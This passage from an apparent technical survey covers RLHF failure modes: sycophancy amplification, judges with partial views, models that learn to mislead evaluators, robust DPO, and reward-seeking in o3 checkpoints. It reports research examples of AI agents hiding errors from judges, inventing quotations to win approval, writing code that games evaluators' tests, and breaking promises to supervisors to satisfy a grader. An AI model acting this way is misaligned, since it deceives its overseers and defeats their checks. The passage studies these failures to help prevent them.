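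Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistaken belief. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where users judge responses to their own prompts, fits this conjecture. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

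### How training magnifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues also use the formula for the KL-penalised policy to show how a bias in the reward affects the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1 point above every correction. The trained policy then agrees 40% of the time when β = 1 and 65% when β = 0.5.

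Corrections can score higher on average and still become less common after training. Suppose that every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 5. Agreeing responses average −0.4. With weak optimisation, β = 10, agreement falls from 20% to 19.7%. With β = 1, it rises to 79%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few charming responses. A developer who tests a lightly trained model could therefore see sycophancy falling and wrongly expect further training to reduce it more.

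Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure comes from responses written under explicit instructions to agree or correct, so it may not hold for responses that a model writes without such instructions.

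Qualities other than agreement can also stand in for usefulness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Singhal and colleagues had earlier trained a model against a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes and obtained longer answers of lower quality. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

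### Judges who see only part of the outcome

A judge who fully shares the developer's goals can still rank by the wrong objective if some of the outcome is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software while the judge sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the judge can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

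In a version with specific utilities, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and skipping the package 0. When the log is silent, the judge believes with probability q that it hides a failure, so the judge values a silent log at −4q.

| Policy | True average | Average as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 2 | 2 |
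| Install, hide errors | 1 | 3 − 2q |
| Skip | 0 | −4q |

Hiding errors looks best whenever q is below ½. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the judge, given unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons and provided that what happened fully determines the log. DPO has the same problem.

A more suspicious judge may cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user dislikes. If the judge doubts that no message means success, RLHF trains the agent to turn on the logging anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first failure deceptive inflation. They prove that a policy that is optimal for RLHF but not for the true objective shows at least one of these failures compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject.

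### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, a model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 hired evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check each program the model wrote. The table shows how the share of answers people approved changed after training, and how often they approved wrong answers.

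| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model fitted to Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, model fitted to judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The programming reward came from running code, so only the question-answering results are direct evidence about learned rewards.

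Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the story, so these models could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained did receive the story, but cut so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer.

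Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they kept the other changes but shortened the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but not the whole difference from the original result. They didn't repeat the human study.

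The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about a well-run RLHF system. It better supports Lang and colleagues' point, because a reward model without access to the story is a judge with partial information. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback.

### Assuming that the bias is small

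One way to handle a biased judge is to train for the worst bias of a limited size. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) assume that for every pair of responses, the judge's probability of preferring each one is within ρ of an ideal judge's. They minimise the DPO-style loss under whichever judge in that range makes it largest, using comparisons between the current policy's responses.

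The worst case has a simple form. Let t again be the difference between two responses in ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. The loss when one response wins differs from the loss when the other wins by β|t|. Shifting the win rate by ρ in the unfavourable direction therefore adds ρβ|t|, and the robust loss is

ordinary loss + ρβ · average of |t|

For a fixed pair, minimising this moves the fitted win rate towards 50% by ρ, or treats the pair as a tie if the judge's rate is within ρ of 50%. With ρ = 0.075, a 55% preference becomes a tie and an 80% preference becomes 72.5%. This protects against slight biases, but if labellers prefer a flattering falsehood 80% of the time, the policy still learns to favour it. Raising ρ can't fix this, because the theory requires ρ to be smaller than every win probability. The honest answer wins only 20% of the time, so ρ must be below 0.2, which leaves the falsehood with a fitted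 win rate above 60%.

Li and colleagues prove that, for the same kind of policy as in the rDPO theorem, their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the robust loss, which may be a poor local optimum. They treat ρ as a setting to tune because the true size of the bias is unknown in practice.

In a simulation with 12 possible responses per prompt and ρ = 0.075, the robust method lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, mainly because it learned almost nothing. Its loss under the ideal judge was 0.6931, or ln 2, which is the loss of a policy unchanged from the reference. The average of |t| was 0.0025, compared with 0.4928 for ordinary training.

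### Correcting a bias that the developer understands

A developer who knows what the bias is can correct it more precisely. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief, choosing the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than under the reference policy. In the example where agreement scored 1 point too high, the penalty is 1 point. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the policy may learn to exploit any flaws in the detector. The method also leaves in place any sycophancy the reference policy already had. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that meet this limit on agreement, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce, but they don't test the method.

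Lang and colleagues consider modelling what a judge with a partial view believes after seeing each log. The developer can then look for utilities that explain the judge's choices given those beliefs. In four simulated tests, this method found the best policy three times, though they attribute one success to luck, while ordinary RLHF never found it. If knowing the judge's beliefs exactly would determine the utilities up to a constant, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned utilities.

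Sometimes the judge's comparisons can't distinguish the true utility function from a harmful one. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. A utility function that assigns an extremely high value to success by an agent that would have hidden an error fits those choices as well as the true one, but would teach the agent to hide errors. Showing the judge more of the outcome removes this ambiguity, as the full story did in Chandna and colleagues' experiment, but it takes more of the judge's time and works only if the judge can understand what is shown.

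### Checking outcomes directly

A developer can avoid relying on the judge by measuring the true outcome for a sample of the trained policy's responses. If trusted experts check 400 random responses for correctness, the standard error of the estimated success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, whatever g is. Wen and colleagues used this kind of check to find that approval had risen but correctness had not.

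Detecting rare disasters requires larger samples. If one response in 1,000 is disastrous, the developer must check about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. The developer must also sample again after further training, because the policy will have changed.

Trusted outcomes can also supply the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgments based on the full outcome, which are harder to collect, with many easier ones based on part of it. All of this assumes that the trusted measure tracks f. That is reasonable for a program with thorough tests, but developers use comparisons mostly for tasks where no such measure exists.

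### What the trained model pursues

Even if the judge rewarded exactly what the developer intends, training wouldn't determine why a model gives good answers. One model might try to do what the developer intends while another tries to do whatever the judge rewards, and both would give the same responses and earn the same reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and memos describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents describing the reverse.

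They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend for harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or company leaders, later versions followed the grader's preference more often. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so a general improvement in recalling the invented documents probably doesn't explain the trend. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader's preference more often than the unmodified models did. However, the evidence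 for a trend during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

Højmark and colleagues describe that run as outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each output instead of comparing outputs. The result therefore doesn't show that learning from pairwise preferences produces reward-seeking. But their definition of a grader includes reward models, so a model trained with RLHF could in principle learn to pursue high scores from its reward model. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't rule this out, because a model that seeks high scores and one that shares the developer's aim would win those comparisons equally often.
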